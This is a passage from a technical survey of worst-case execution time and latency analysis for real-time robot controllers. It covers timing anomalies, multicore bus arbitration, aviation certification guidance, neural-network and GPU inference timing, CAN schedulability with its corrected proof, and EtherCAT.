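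There is also no definitive rule for choosing the threshold $u$. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, avoid the choice by using inequalities that hold for any distribution, such as

$$P(C \ge b) \le \frac{E(C^k)}{b^k}$$

for any positive $k$, where $E$ denotes the average over all possible runs. The price is more pessimism. For one function in the Autoware self-driving software, an earlier method based on this inequality put the time exceeded once in 1,000 runs at about twice the longest time observed. Toba and colleagues replaced the power $C^k$ with functions that level off, so that a few very long runs count for less. This tightened the results, but engineers still have to estimate the average from a sample, which may contain too few of the longest runs.

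### When a faster step lengthens the run

On many processors, assuming the slowest outcome for every instruction can underestimate the worst-case execution time, because a locally faster event, such as finding an instruction in the cache, can make the whole run longer. This effect is called a timing anomaly.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues give an example in which a cache miss shortens execution. A processor with two multiplier units runs four multiplications, the fourth of which needs the result of the third. If the first instruction is in the cache, the first two multiplications occupy both units, which delays the third and therefore the fourth, and the sequence takes 16 cycles. If the first instruction is not in the cache, it starts late and leaves a unit free for the third. The fourth can then start earlier too, and the sequence takes 13 cycles.

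Wilhelm and colleagues describe an anomaly with a different cause on a real processor, the Motorola ColdFire 5307. It fetches instructions beyond a branch before it has evaluated the branch condition. If it fetches from the wrong path, it has to undo the work, and the unwanted instructions have displaced useful ones from the cache. A cache miss can prevent the wrong fetch and so save more time than the miss itself takes.

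On processors with timing anomalies, a static analysis has to follow both the cache hit and the cache miss whenever it cannot rule one out, which greatly increases the work. Anomalies also make testing less reliable, because a test that starts with an empty cache may not produce the longest run.

Whole programs can show the same effect when they share a processor. *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) studies chips that combine different kinds of processing unit. If one task finishes early, the scheduler may start the others in a different order, and the last of them may finish later. Simulating the schedule with every task at its WCET can therefore underestimate the worst-case response time. The paper proposes restricting the order in which tasks run and the units they may use. In the experiments, this removed the anomalies and shortened the worst-case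 response time by an average of 5% to 25%.

### Cores that share a memory bus

Most current processors have several cores, which run programs at the same time. The cores usually share a cache and the bus to main memory, so a program's execution time depends on what the other cores are doing.

In a shared cache, the number of misses can depend on the order of accesses. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider two programs on different cores that each read their own item twice, where both items map to the same place in the cache. There are two misses if one program makes both its reads before the other starts, but four if the programs take turns. One solution is to give each core its own part of the cache.

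The bus needs a rule for deciding which core goes next. If one core always has priority, it can keep the others waiting for as long as it has requests, and nobody can bound their delay without knowing its program. Time-division arbitration solves this by giving each core a fixed slot in a repeating schedule. A core may use the bus only in its own slot, whether or not the others need theirs. With $N$ cores, slots of $s$ cycles and requests that take $r$ cycles, the longest wait is

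$$d_{\text{TD}} = (N-1)s + (r-1)$$

For four cores, slots of 4 cycles and requests of 2 cycles, the longest wait is 13 cycles. It occurs when a request arrives with only one cycle left in its core's slot. The request needs two cycles, so it must wait for that cycle and the other three cores' slots to pass. A request that arrives earlier in the slot does not wait.

Round-robin arbitration also lets the cores take turns, but it skips any core that has no request. In the worst case, a request waits for one request from each of the other cores:

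$$d_{\text{RR}} = (N-1)r$$

With the same numbers, that is 6 cycles. Neither formula depends on which programs the other cores run, so engineers can analyse each program separately.

Jalle and colleagues compared time-division and round-robin arbitration on simulated processors with automotive benchmark programs. Time-division arbitration gave WCET estimates about 2% tighter, but average performance was 10% worse because slots went unused. The 2% advantage depends on knowing the exact cycle of every bus access. Otherwise the analysis must use the longest wait for every request, and round-robin estimates were then tighter by 7.6% on four cores and 10% on eight. Exact access times are hard to obtain for programs with branches and loops, so the comparison favours round-robin in most practical cases.

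Better analysis can narrow the gap. In *Bus-Aware Multicore WCET Analysis through TDMA Offset Bounds*, Kelter, Falk and colleagues track the range of positions in the bus schedule at which each block can start. The analysis then adds no delay to the bound for a request that can only arrive early in its own slot. On 26 benchmarks, their method was as precise as the best earlier one and much faster.

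Panić and colleagues found a case in which time-division arbitration gives lower execution-time estimates than round-robin, by 9% on average. They measure complete runs, which already include the waits for the bus. In their four-core example, the schedule repeats every 16 cycles, so a run that starts at an unfavourable point would wait at most 15 cycles and then proceed exactly like the fastest run. Adding 15 cycles to the measured time of the whole program is therefore enough, however many bus requests the program makes. This holds only on a processor without timing anomalies, because with them an early request could delay the rest of the run.

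### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation has some of the most detailed official guidance on WCET evidence. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, lists worst-case execution timing as a point to check when reviewing source code but does not prescribe a method of analysis.

The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) in the United States and EASA's *AMC 20-193* (2022) in Europe give guidance on processors with several cores. Both warn that interference between cores can leave safety-critical software without enough time to finish. The FAA document is not legally binding but describes one acceptable way to meet the regulations. It applies when at least one program or the processor is assigned level A, B or C, the three most critical of five assurance levels.

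The FAA asks applicants to identify every channel through which programs on different cores could delay one another, such as a shared cache, and to verify their countermeasures. At level C, applicants may skip this analysis if the programs do not need strict separation, but they must then test all the software together. They must also show that every program has enough time to finish when all the software is running in its final configuration.

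Applicants may determine each program's WCET separately if the platform guarantees that no program exceeds its allotted time, whatever the other cores are doing. They may also do so for a single program if they show that they have dealt with the interference affecting it. Otherwise, they must determine the WCET by analysis and confirm it by a test on the actual processor with all the software running. The test cannot prove the bound, although a run that exceeds it would disprove it. The FAA prefers the real processor to a simulation because the chip's internal mechanisms are proprietary and a simulation is less likely to reproduce them.

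These rules are a useful standard for a factory robot, although they do not apply to one. A controller that meets its deadline when tested alone may miss it when a camera program runs on another core.

### Processors built for predictable timing

Some researchers would rather change the processor than improve the analysis. Schoeberl and colleagues argue that designers of real-time systems should choose the processor with the lowest WCET bound, even if it is slower on average. If one processor runs a controller in 0.2 ms on average with a bound of 1.4 ms, and another takes 0.5 ms on average with a bound of 0.8 ms, only the second is guaranteed to meet a 1 ms deadline.

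Such processors include Patmos, a research design with caches that make analysis easier, and a multicore processor from XMOS whose hardware switches rapidly between several threads. XMOS supports its processor with a WCET tool. A compiler can go further by producing single-path code, which executes the same instructions for every input. The program runs both sides of each branch, keeps only the required result, and repeats each loop the maximum number of times. In the torque example, blocks C and D would both run for every joint, and the program would always take 870 cycles. That exceeds the ordinary version's bound of 800, but on suitable hardware a single measurement establishes the 870-cycle time.

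Schoeberl and colleagues compared single-path code with WCET analysis of ordinary code on Patmos. For seven of the nine programs that compiled and ran correctly in both forms, the single-path version took longer than the ordinary version's WCET bound, in one case by 61%. For the other two, it ran faster than the bound, which suggests that those bounds were loose. The tools were also immature, as the analyser failed to produce a bound for seven further benchmarks, and two more had invalid loop limits.

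Predictable processors leave out features such as branch prediction and out-of-order execution, which makes them slower on average. This is the main objection to them, but it hardly matters for a control program running on its own. A program that finishes in 0.2 ms still has to wait for the next control cycle, so finishing sooner does not make the robot react more often.

The objection is stronger when the same chip also has to process camera images or plan motions, which could use the saved time. FlexPRET, another research processor, is a compromise. It reserves fixed slots for threads with hard deadlines and lets other threads use any that are idle, so the controller's guarantee does not depend on keeping the rest of the processor idle.

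## How long a learned controller takes to run

Static analysis of execution time requires an iteration limit for every loop and the longest path through the code. The design of many neural networks determines both, so a learned controller can be easier to analyse than the hand-written one it replaces.

### Networks with fixed layers

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers in a fixed order. In the most common kind of layer, each output $y_i$ is a weighted sum of all the inputs $x_j$, followed by a simple function $f$:

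$$y_i = f\Big(b_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}x_j\Big), \qquad i = 1,\dots,m$$

The weights $w$ and offsets $b$ stay fixed after training. The code for a layer loops over its $m$ outputs and, for each one, over its $n$ inputs, so it always does $m \times n$ multiplications. The largest flight network that Cao and colleagues trained takes 12 numbers describing the drone's motion, passes them through two layers of 32 units and outputs four rotor thrusts. It does $12 \times 32 + 32 \times 32 + 32 \times 4 = 1{,}536$ multiplications per control cycle, whether the drone is hovering or falling.

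The small spread in these networks' inference times, fewer than four processor cycles, is consistent with this. Cao and colleagues attribute the small spread to the networks' fixed size and lack of data-dependent branches.

The input can still slightly affect the running time. A library routine for $f$ may use one formula for small arguments and another for large ones, and some processors are slower with numbers extremely close to zero. Skipping multiplications by zero makes the running time depend more on the input, because the number of zeros changes with the input. An engineer who wants a tight bound would leave that optimisation out, even though it lowers the average running time.

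### Work that depends on the input

A program that processes a list of detected objects takes longer in a crowded scene. *UrgenGo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes software for a self-driving bus and gives timings for a path-finding program. One step took 0.028 ms when the input made up 22 blocks of work and 0.037 ms when it made up 32. The time can also grow faster than the list. If a program compares every pair of objects to remove duplicates, 20 objects need 190 comparisons and 200 objects need 19,900. A maximum list length restores a fixed loop bound, but the designer then has to decide which objects the robot may ignore.

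Early exits save work on easy inputs. The network has an extra output partway through, and the program skips the remaining layers if that output looks reliable enough. Suppose twelve layers take 20 µs each and a check after the fourth takes 5 µs. If 90% of inputs exit at the check, the mean execution time falls from 240 µs to 101 µs, but the WCET rises to 245 µs because the remaining inputs go through the check and all twelve layers.

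Many VLA models produce their output one token at a time. A token is a small unit of text or a coded piece of an action, and each one needs another run of the network. The number of runs is constant if a model always outputs seven tokens, one per joint, but varies with the length of the plan if the model first writes one in words. At 5 ms per token, the seven action tokens take 35 ms and a 40-token plan adds 200 ms. Later tokens tend to take longer because each run takes all the earlier ones into account. Capping the number of tokens bounds the number of runs but may cut the output off before the action is complete.

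The execution time of iterative sampling is usually easier to bound. A diffusion policy, for example, starts from random numbers and refines them into a sequence of actions, running the network once per refinement. Ten refinements take ten times as long as one, but if the number is fixed, the execution time is as predictable as that of a single run. It varies only if the program stops as soon as the result seems good enough.

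Memory allocation can make the run time of even a fixed network unpredictable, because the operating system may have a free block of memory ready or may have to search for one. Marshall, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, faced this problem at MAST Upgrade, a British tokamak (a ring-shaped fusion machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields). Its control system permits memory allocation only during start-up. So the team rejected three common inference programs that could not avoid allocating memory during inference, and chose one designed for microcontrollers, although their computer was far more powerful.

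The first call to a matrix routine took about 80 µs because the routine had to create worker threads, and later calls took 8 to 12 µs. A designer can make the first call before the controller takes over, when no deadline applies yet.

### Controllers that search for the best command

Classical controllers can also have varying execution times. Model predictive control, a widely used classical method, solves an optimisation problem in every control cycle. The controller predicts the robot's motion over the next few dozen steps, searches for the commands that minimise a cost function within the actuators' limits, and applies only the first of them.

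The number of iterations the search takes depends on the robot's state. During smooth motion, the previous solution is nearly right, so a few iterations are enough. After a sudden push, the old solution may be far off and several limits may apply at once. The longest computations can therefore come when the robot most needs a prompt command.

For some problems, an engineer can certify the number of iterations in advance. One simple method takes a step downhill on the cost and then cuts back any command that exceeds its limit. Let $z_i$ be the planned commands after $i$ iterations, $z^*$ the best possible ones, and $\kappa$ the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the cost. For a bowl-shaped (strongly convex) cost and a suitable step size,

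$$\|z_i - z^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^i \|z_0 - z^*\|^2$$

With $\kappa = 10$, reducing the error to a thousandth of its starting value takes at most 132 iterations. At 5 µs per iteration that is 0.66 ms, which fits in a 1 ms period if the other delays are small. The actuators' limits also bound the starting error, so the certificate covers every state. The certificate is pessimistic, though, since the search might need only 15 iterations on most cycles. Limits on the robot's position or speed make the problem harder, because the program can no longer enforce them by cutting back each command.

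Stopping the optimiser after a fixed number of iterations without such a certificate bounds the time but not the error. Another option is to train a network to imitate the optimiser. The network takes the same time in every state, so its timing is easier to analyse than the optimiser's, but its structure does not ensure that its commands keep the robot within its limits.

### A levitating carrier with a 250 µs period

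Beckhoff's XPlanar system moves goods around a factory on flat carriers that float a few millimetres above tiles full of coils. Static magnetic fields cannot hold a carrier stably, so a controller has to keep correcting the coil currents. It runs every 250 µs (4 kHz), and a single overrun causes a real-time fault.

In *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control*, Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann (2025) replaced the manufacturer's controller with a neural network trained to imitate it on about 4.6 hours of recorded data. In each cycle, the network takes 150 magnetic field readings and six numbers for the desired position and orientation, and outputs the currents for 24 coils. On the real system, it kept the carrier stable through sudden jumps in the target and under loads of up to 325 g, although the training data contained no loads.

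The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one cycle to the next, but it does the same amount of work each cycle. Each layer has three sets of weights for its input and three for its memory, so a first layer of 256 units with 156 inputs needs $3 \times 256 \times (156 + 256) = 316{,}416$ multiplications. Hartmann and colleagues ran three versions of the network a million times each on one core of an Intel desktop processor, outside the control of the ordinary operating system. The multiplication counts below are calculated from the layer sizes, and the times are the longest they measured.

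| Recurrent layers | Multiplications in these layers | Measured maximum, optimised code | Measured maximum, simple code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 256 units | 0.71 million | 137 µs | 965 µs |
| 4 layers of 256 units | 1.50 million | 242 µs | 1,934 µs |
| 2 layers of 512 units | 2.60 million | 478 µs | 3,717 µs |

The optimised code uses instructions that process several numbers at once and approximates the functions between layers. Without these optimisations, all three networks would have missed the deadline.

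Hartmann and colleagues chose the four-layer network because shallower ones did not generalise well enough to levitate the carrier robustly. That network's slowest inference left 8 µs, about 3% of the period, for everything else in the cycle. In the PX4 drone controller mentioned earlier, preparing the inputs and processing the outputs took 45 µs on a much slower processor.

### What a million runs establish

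Hartmann and colleagues call these times worst-case execution times, but they are measured maxima. A single run of 478 µs is enough to show that the largest network cannot guarantee a 250 µs deadline. The other two networks had no late runs in the test, which is evidence that they can meet the deadline but does not guarantee that they always will.

One million cycles at 4 kHz last 250 seconds, a little over four minutes. Suppose each cycle has the same probability $p$ of being late, independently of the others. The probability of a million cycles without a late one is then

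$$(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000}$$

which equals 5% when $p$ is about $3 \times 10^{-6}$. At 95% confidence, the test therefore limits the rate to about three late cycles in a million. An hour contains 14.4 million cycles, so the test leaves open the possibility of up to 43 late cycles an hour.

Longer tests lower this limit only in proportion to their length. Three hours without a late cycle would lower it to one late cycle an hour, and a full day to one every eight hours. Reaching the aviation target of $10^{-9}$ failures an hour this way would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

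It is also optimistic to assume that slow cycles occur independently. The four-layer network has about 6 MB of weights in its recurrent layers, and the processor needs all of them in every cycle. If other activity pushes them out of the cache, many successive cycles may be slow. If that activity occurs once an hour, a four-minute test will probably miss it.

However, counting late cycles ignores how close the other cycles came to being late. The network with two layers of 256 units has the same limit of 43 late cycles an hour, although its slowest run finished 113 µs before the deadline. Most engineers would rightly trust it more. To justify that trust with a number, they would need either a model of the tail, which brings the difficulties of extreme-value theory, or a static bound. Static analysis could easily handle the network's loops, but an accurate timing model of the Intel processor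 would be hard to obtain.

### Means, percentiles and maxima

Cao and colleagues base a stronger conclusion about their flight networks on weaker statistics. Their inference times of 10 to 259 µs are means over 1,000 runs, and their jitter figure is a standard deviation, so neither is a maximum. Even if none of the 1,000 runs was late, by the same calculation the rate of late cycles could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or about 1,080 an hour at 100 Hz.

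At 100 Hz the period is 10 ms, so the slowest network would be late only if one run took 38 times the mean. That is hard to imagine on a simple microcontroller unless another program holds the processor. This margin is better evidence that the network will finish on time than the number of runs is. However, Cao and colleagues timed the networks on a different microcontroller from the one that flew the drone.

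The tokamak is a less comfortable case. Marshall and colleagues use their networks to estimate how the plasma's shape responds to changes in the coil currents. From this, the control system computes a matrix that converts a desired change of shape into changes of current. The shape controller runs at 10 kHz, so its period is 100 µs. On a development computer, the time from sending a request to receiving the result was as follows:

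| | Mean | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 50 µs | 65 µs | 65 µs | 190 µs |
| Eight networks, averaged | 590 µs | 730 µs | 890 µs | 930 µs |

One network takes half the 100 µs period on average, but the percentiles imply that between 1% and 5% of requests took longer than the full period. If the controller had to wait for each result, it would be late 100 to 500 times a second. The slowest 1% of requests could also have taken far longer than 190 µs, which is only the 99th percentile.

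Marshall and colleagues avoid the problem by running the shape controller without waiting for the eight networks that compute its matrix. The controller runs every 100 µs with the latest matrix it has, while the networks run on separate processor cores. On the actual control system, a new matrix arrived every 5 to 5.6 ms, so the controller used each one for 50 to 56 cycles. If inference is slow, the controller uses an older matrix, but the command is not delayed.

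The update interval on the real system was more than eight times the mean request time in the development test. Marshall and colleagues used generic code and expect code tuned to the hardware to be faster. Until someone measures the tuned code, the shorter time applies only to the development computer.

### A static bound on four cores

ACETONE is a French research tool that turns a trained network into C code simple enough for static analysis. The code reserves all its memory in advance and runs the layers in a fixed order. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) extends the tool to divide a network among several cores. The test case is an image network based on GoogLeNet, with four parallel branches in some parts.

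A static analyser first computed a bound on each layer's execution time. A scheduling program then assigned layers to cores, and wherever one core needed a result from another, the calculation used the later of the two finishing times. The total was $2.90 \times 10^{10}$ cycles on one core and $2.68 \times 10^{10}$ on four, a reduction of 8%.

Four cores help so little because two large layers near the start account for 83% of the total and the schedule does not divide them. The part with parallel branches improved by 46%, but even if it took no time, the total would fall by only 17%. At one billion cycles per second, the four-core bound would be 27 seconds, which is too long for a control loop, so this network serves only as a test of the method.

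Aït-Aïssa and colleagues computed the bounds for a simpler ARM-based processor because the analyser did not support the chip on which they ran the code. On the real chip, the measured total fell from $2.42 \times 10^9$ to $2.22 \times 10^9$ cycles, again 8%. The bound is about twelve times the measurement, but because the two figures are for different hardware, comparing them cannot show how pessimistic the analysis is or confirm that the bound is safe.

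The agreement on 8% is also weaker than it looks. In the measurements, the parallel part improved by 31%, not 46%. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues attribute the difference to the time a core spends waiting for another to read the shared buffer. The 31% improvement saved 86 million cycles, but the measured total fell by 200 million. The large layers took almost exactly as long as before, so they do not account for the rest.

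The bound's main omission is interference between cores. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues assume that a margin added to every WCET will cover it, but their measurements suggest that the margin might have to be large. Loading the input took 3.4 times as long when all four cores did it at once, and for another layer, one of ten measurements was about twice the others. Without an analysis of the shared memory, nobody can say whether a given margin is enough, and aviation authorities ask for evidence that it is on multi-core processors.

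### The aviation standard for machine learning

Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, are jointly preparing ED-324, a standard for developing machine learning for aircraft. In March 2026, Aït-Aïssa and colleagues still described it as an unpublished draft.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) outline its approach and that of a related EASA concept paper in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. Both documents cover only supervised networks that finish training before use. That would include a network trained to imitate an existing controller, but not flight policies that learn by trial and error. Both are also limited to functions whose failure would be Minor or Major, the least critical classes, which excludes any network whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

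The draft divides development into two stages. Engineers first design, train and verify the network. They then implement it on the aircraft's computer and show that it still has the properties they verified. An exact description of the network connects the stages.

EASA's concept paper suggests developing the implementation under DO-178C, so the usual WCET questions remain. The second stage also restricts how much engineers can speed up a network. Engineers often save time by computing with shorter, less precise numbers. Valot and colleagues tried this on a recurrent network that estimates a helicopter's weight, allowing a difference of at most 0.008 from the original output. The outputs stayed within that limit with 14-bit and 16-bit integers, but not with 12-bit integers. One 16-bit floating-point format passed and another failed. An engineer who shortens the numbers to meet a deadline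 therefore has to verify the outputs again.

### Graphics processors

Aviation is not yet ready to use dedicated accelerators, according to Aït-Aïssa and colleagues, but most large neural networks in robots run on graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU runs a network as a sequence of small programs called kernels, each of which spreads its work over many arithmetic units. The main processor (CPU) normally has to launch each kernel.

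Zhu and colleagues examined an object-detection network that consists of 323 kernels and takes 20 ms to run. Launching the kernels occupied the CPU for 7 ms. A GPU also cannot interrupt a block of work once it has started, so an urgent network may have to wait for a less urgent one. When a second detector shared the GPU, the first one's 95th-percentile latency rose by 30% even though it had the higher priority. Zhu and colleagues built a scheduler that delays less urgent kernels, and it cut the share of missed deadlines by 61% compared with the best earlier method. The scheduler is useful for soft deadlines, but it does not guarantee an upper bound on latency.

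Partitioning the GPU works better, within limits. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) ran two networks side by side and counted how often one exceeded its time allowance as the other became busier. On a data-centre GPU that can partition both its arithmetic units and its memory, a medium-sized network almost never overran, but larger ones did at high load.

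The Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices, can reserve arithmetic units for a program but cannot partition its memory. Reserving units failed to isolate two networks running at the same time, because together they brought the board close to its 20 W power limit and its clock dropped suddenly to about half its maximum speed. On a larger board with the same number of units per network and the same clock speed, but more power available, overruns fell drastically. A timing test that runs one network at a time would miss this slowdown, because it results from the networks' combined power draw.

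Another approach removes the CPU from the loop. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) start a program on the GPU once and leave it running. The program checks for new sensor data, processes them, sends the result to the output and checks again, without waking the CPU. They compared this with a conventional arrangement in which camera data also went straight into the GPU's memory but the CPU directed each step.

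Both were tested on a camera connected to a display by measuring how long a flash of light in front of the camera took to appear on the screen. Jitter here is the difference between the longest and shortest times.

| | CPU directs each step | GPU runs the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Camera to display, mean | 16.2 ms | 12.81 ms |
| Camera to display, maximum | 18.83 ms | 13.35 ms |
| Camera to display, jitter | 4.83 ms | 0.66 ms |
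| Software processing, mean | 0.96 ms | 0.30 ms |
| Software processing, maximum | 2.60 ms | 0.31 ms |
| Software processing, jitter | 1.70 ms | 0.01 ms |

When the GPU runs the loop, the software adds almost no variation, so most of the remaining 0.66 ms must come from the camera, the data link or the display.

Running the loop on the GPU helped most when the CPU was busy with other work. Sinha and colleagues ran five image networks 50,000 times each while other programs used the disk and memory. Although the CPU process that launched the networks had a core to itself, a rare delay on the CPU side gave one network a jitter of 97.99 ms, against a median time of 832 µs. With the loop on the GPU, jitter was between 9 and 86 µs for all five networks. Median times were similar in the two arrangements, so they would not have revealed this difference.

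In a simpler test with a 1 kHz loop, the improvement was modest, from 239 to 189 µs. The method also requires fixed memory, a constant clock speed and a reserved share of the GPU. Programs on the same GPU can still interfere with one another through the cache and memory, and delays rose when Sinha and colleagues ran five loops instead of one. They removed one large source of variation but do not claim that work on the GPU is deterministic, and the times in the table are still measured maxima. They leave connecting such a loop to motors for future work.

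Removing the operating system takes the same idea further. Jiang and Kirincich (2026), in *AEG*, ran an image network this way on an AMD chip with an array of small processors, and the standard deviation of its latency was 0.03% of the mean. The standard deviation measures typical variation, so it does not put an upper bound on the slowest run.

### Processors designed for predictable inference

Engineers can also build a processor whose timing is easy to analyse, rather than try to make a fast one predictable. *MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik et al., 2025) describes such a processor for neural networks. Each worker core has its own small memory, which no other worker core can use, so the worker cores cannot delay one another. A separate management core copies weights and results between these memories and the main memory, following a timetable that engineers compute before the run. Only the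 main memory's access time varies, and the timetable allows for the worst case.

Kirschner and colleagues tested a prototype of the design on a reprogrammable chip by multiplying two matrices of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, the kind of operation that takes up most of the time in an image network. The times hardly varied over 100 runs. The version with eight cores took a median of 729 million cycles, or 4.33 seconds at its highest clock speed. At that rate, the 1.5 million multiplications in the magnetic-levitation network would take about 6 ms, 24 times its period, so the prototype would miss the deadline despite its predictable timing. A production chip would be faster.

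Kirschner and colleagues had not yet run a complete network because they did not yet have the compiler that would create its timetable. The timetable also requires data to move in the same way for every input. Ordinary image networks meet this condition. Engineers would need further assumptions to fix a timetable for networks whose structure changes from one input to the next, or for code that skips zeros.

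## Bus latency and the delay from sensor to actuator

A bound on the controller's execution time covers only one term of the cycle inequality. Sensor readings and commands also have to cross a network, usually a field bus, which links a machine's controllers, sensors and actuators. The network's latency also needs a bound, which depends mostly on how the devices take turns transmitting.

### The parts of a message's delay

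Suppose a small processor in a robot's elbow measures the joint angle and sends it to the controller. The processor's program first has to detect the new value and queue a message. The message then waits until the bus is free. Its transmission time is the number of bits divided by the bus speed. The controller then has to read the message. If it checks for messages once per millisecond, one that arrives just after a check waits almost a millisecond.

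The wait for the bus is the hardest part to bound, because it depends on what every other device sends. On the original form of Ethernet, two devices that transmitted at once corrupted each other's messages, and each tried again after a random delay. Robert, Georges and colleagues (2012) point out in *Minimum Cycle Time Analysis of Ethernet-Based Real-Time Protocols* that such a network cannot guarantee delivery within any fixed time. Field buses replace the random delay with a rule that determines which device may transmit.

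### CAN: the most urgent message goes first

Bosch began developing the Controller Area Network (CAN) for cars in 1983, and robots use it as well. Every CAN message has a unique number that also serves as its priority, with lower numbers more urgent. When the bus becomes free, every device with a message waiting sends its number bit by bit and reads the wire at the same time. If two devices send different bits, the 0 overrides the 1. A device that sends a 1 but reads a 0 stops, because another device has a more urgent message. The device with the most urgent message continues without having lost any time, and no other device may interrupt it until it has finished.

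*Controller Area Network (CAN) schedulability analysis* (Davis, Burns and colleagues, 2007) calculates the longest time a message can take. A message with eight bytes of data and a short identifier occupies up to 135 bits, including the checksum, the gap before the next message and the extra bits that the sender inserts to break up long runs of identical bits. Sending 135 bits takes 135 µs at CAN's top speed of 1 Mbit/s.

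For a message $m$, let $J_m$ be the longest time the sending program takes to queue it, $w_m$ the longest wait for the bus and $C_m$ the transmission time. The worst-case response time is

$$R_m = J_m + w_m + C_m$$

The wait has two causes. A less urgent message may have started just before $m$ joined the queue, and the longest such message blocks the bus for a time $B_m$. More urgent messages can then go first, some of them more than once if the wait is long. With $T_k$ for the period of message $k$ and $\tau$ for the duration of one bit, this gives

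$$w_m = B_m + \sum_{k \text{ more urgent than } m} \left\lceil \frac{w_m + J_k + \tau}{T_k} \right\rceil C_k$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Since $w_m$ appears on both sides, the engineer starts with $w_m = B_m$, computes the right-hand side, inserts the result and repeats until the value stops changing.

On a 1 Mbit/s bus where every message takes 135 µs to send, has a period of 1 ms and joins the queue without delay, the third most urgent message can take up to 540 µs to arrive. In the worst case, a less urgent message has just started, so the calculation begins with a wait of 135 µs. Each of the two more urgent messages can occur once in that time, which raises the wait to 135 + 135 + 135 = 405 µs. Each can still occur only once within 405 µs, so the wait doesn't increase further. The message's own transmission adds another 135 µs, which brings the total to 540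 µs.

Each further step down in priority adds 135 µs. The sixth message can take up to 945 µs, and the seventh up to 1,080 µs, so it can miss a 1 ms deadline. A seven-joint arm with one reading and one command per joint would need 14 messages per cycle, or 1.89 ms of bus time, so a single CAN bus of this kind could not run it at 1 kHz.

The 540 µs figure also holds only if there are no transmission errors. After an error, CAN sends up to 31 bits of error signal and repeats the message, which adds at most 166 µs here and brings the total to 706 µs. The engineer therefore has to assume a maximum number of errors. The calculation also requires every device to keep to its stated period. A faulty device that sends urgent messages continuously can block all the others, which is one reason Davis and colleagues give for not using basic CAN in safety-critical systems.

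### How the proof for CAN went wrong

Ken Tindell and Alan Burns published the first version of this analysis in 1994. Before that, car makers typically loaded a CAN bus to only 30 or 40% of its capacity and relied on extensive testing. With the analysis, they could load it to about 80%. Volvo used the analysis for the S80, a commercial tool followed, and more than 200 papers cited the work.

The analysis was wrong. Bril, Lukkien and colleagues, in *Message response time analysis for ideal controller area network (CAN) refuted*, showed that it could give response times that were too short, and Davis and colleagues, a team that included Burns, published the full correction in 2007. Their counterexample needs only three messages, each taking 1 ms on a slower bus. Message A has a period and deadline of 2.5 ms. B and C have periods of 3.5 ms and deadlines of 3.25 ms. The old analysis gives C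 a worst-case response time of 3 ms, so C appears safe. If all three join the queue at time zero, the bus carries the following:

| Time on the bus | Message | Joined the queue at | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 ms | A | 0 ms | 1 ms |
| 1–2 ms | B | 0 ms | 2 ms |
| 2–3 ms | C | 0 ms | 3 ms |
| 3–4 ms | A | 2.5 ms | 1.5 ms |
| 4–5 ms | B | 3.5 ms | 1.5 ms |
| 5–6 ms | A | 5 ms | 1 ms |
| 6–7 ms | C | 3.5 ms | 3.5 ms |

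The second C misses its deadline by 0.25 ms. The old analysis covered only the first C, on the assumption that once C had been sent on time, no higher-priority message could still be waiting. That assumption holds for programs on a processor where urgent work can interrupt other work. On CAN, the second A could not interrupt the first C, and the backlog delayed the second C.

The corrected method finds the longest time the bus can stay busy with messages at least as urgent as $m$, calculates the response time of each instance of $m$ sent in that interval, and takes the largest. A simpler, more cautious repair replaces $B_m$ with the larger of $B_m$ and $C_m$. In the 540 µs example, $B_m$ and $C_m$ are equal, so the result stands. The old formula is correct for any message if at least one less urgent message is as long or longer.

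This is also why the mistake probably did little harm. The commercial tool always made the pessimistic assumption that the longest possible message was blocking, whatever the priorities, so its results were safe despite the undiscovered error. Many car makers used only maximum-length messages, so at most the least urgent message was at risk. Davis and colleagues consider missed deadlines from this cause extremely unlikely in cars on the road.

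A low load would not have been enough protection, because the old analysis also gives wrong results for some artificial sets of messages that keep the bus less than 1% busy. A simple check would have exposed the flaw much earlier. If the periods of B and C shrink to 3.25 ms, the three messages need more than 100% of the bus's capacity, yet the old analysis still passes them. Anyone who relies on a timing proof can test it on such impossible cases.

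Even a correct proof applies only to devices that behave as it assumes. The CAN analysis assumes that each device offers its most urgent message first. Davis, Kollmann and colleagues (2011), in *Controller Area Network (CAN) Schedulability Analysis with FIFO queues*, note that some device drivers instead send messages in order of arrival, so an urgent message can wait behind a less urgent one from the same device.

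### EtherCAT: one frame for every device

EtherCAT, which Beckhoff introduced in 2003, avoids competition for the bus by allowing only one device to start a transmission. The main device, normally the robot's controller, sends a frame (a block of data with an address and a checksum) that passes through all the other devices in turn. According to the EtherCAT Technology Group, the industry body behind the standard, each device uses dedicated hardware to read its commands and insert its measurements as the frame passes through. The last device sends the frame back.

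The worst case is then mostly a matter of counting. For $n$ devices in a line, each delaying the frame by $\ell$, with a signal delay of $\delta$ per cable, Robert and colleagues give the minimum communication time per cycle as

$$\Gamma = (2n-1)\ell + 2n\delta + \frac{8\,(40 + \max(44,\; n(12+x)))}{S}$$

where $x$ is the number of data bytes per device and $S$ is the bus speed in bits per second. The formula holds as long as all the data fit in one frame. Seven joints with eight bytes each produce a frame that takes 14.4 µs at 100 Mbit/s. If each device adds 1 µs and the cables are short, the total is about 27 µs. CAN would need 1.89 ms to carry readings and commands for the same arm.

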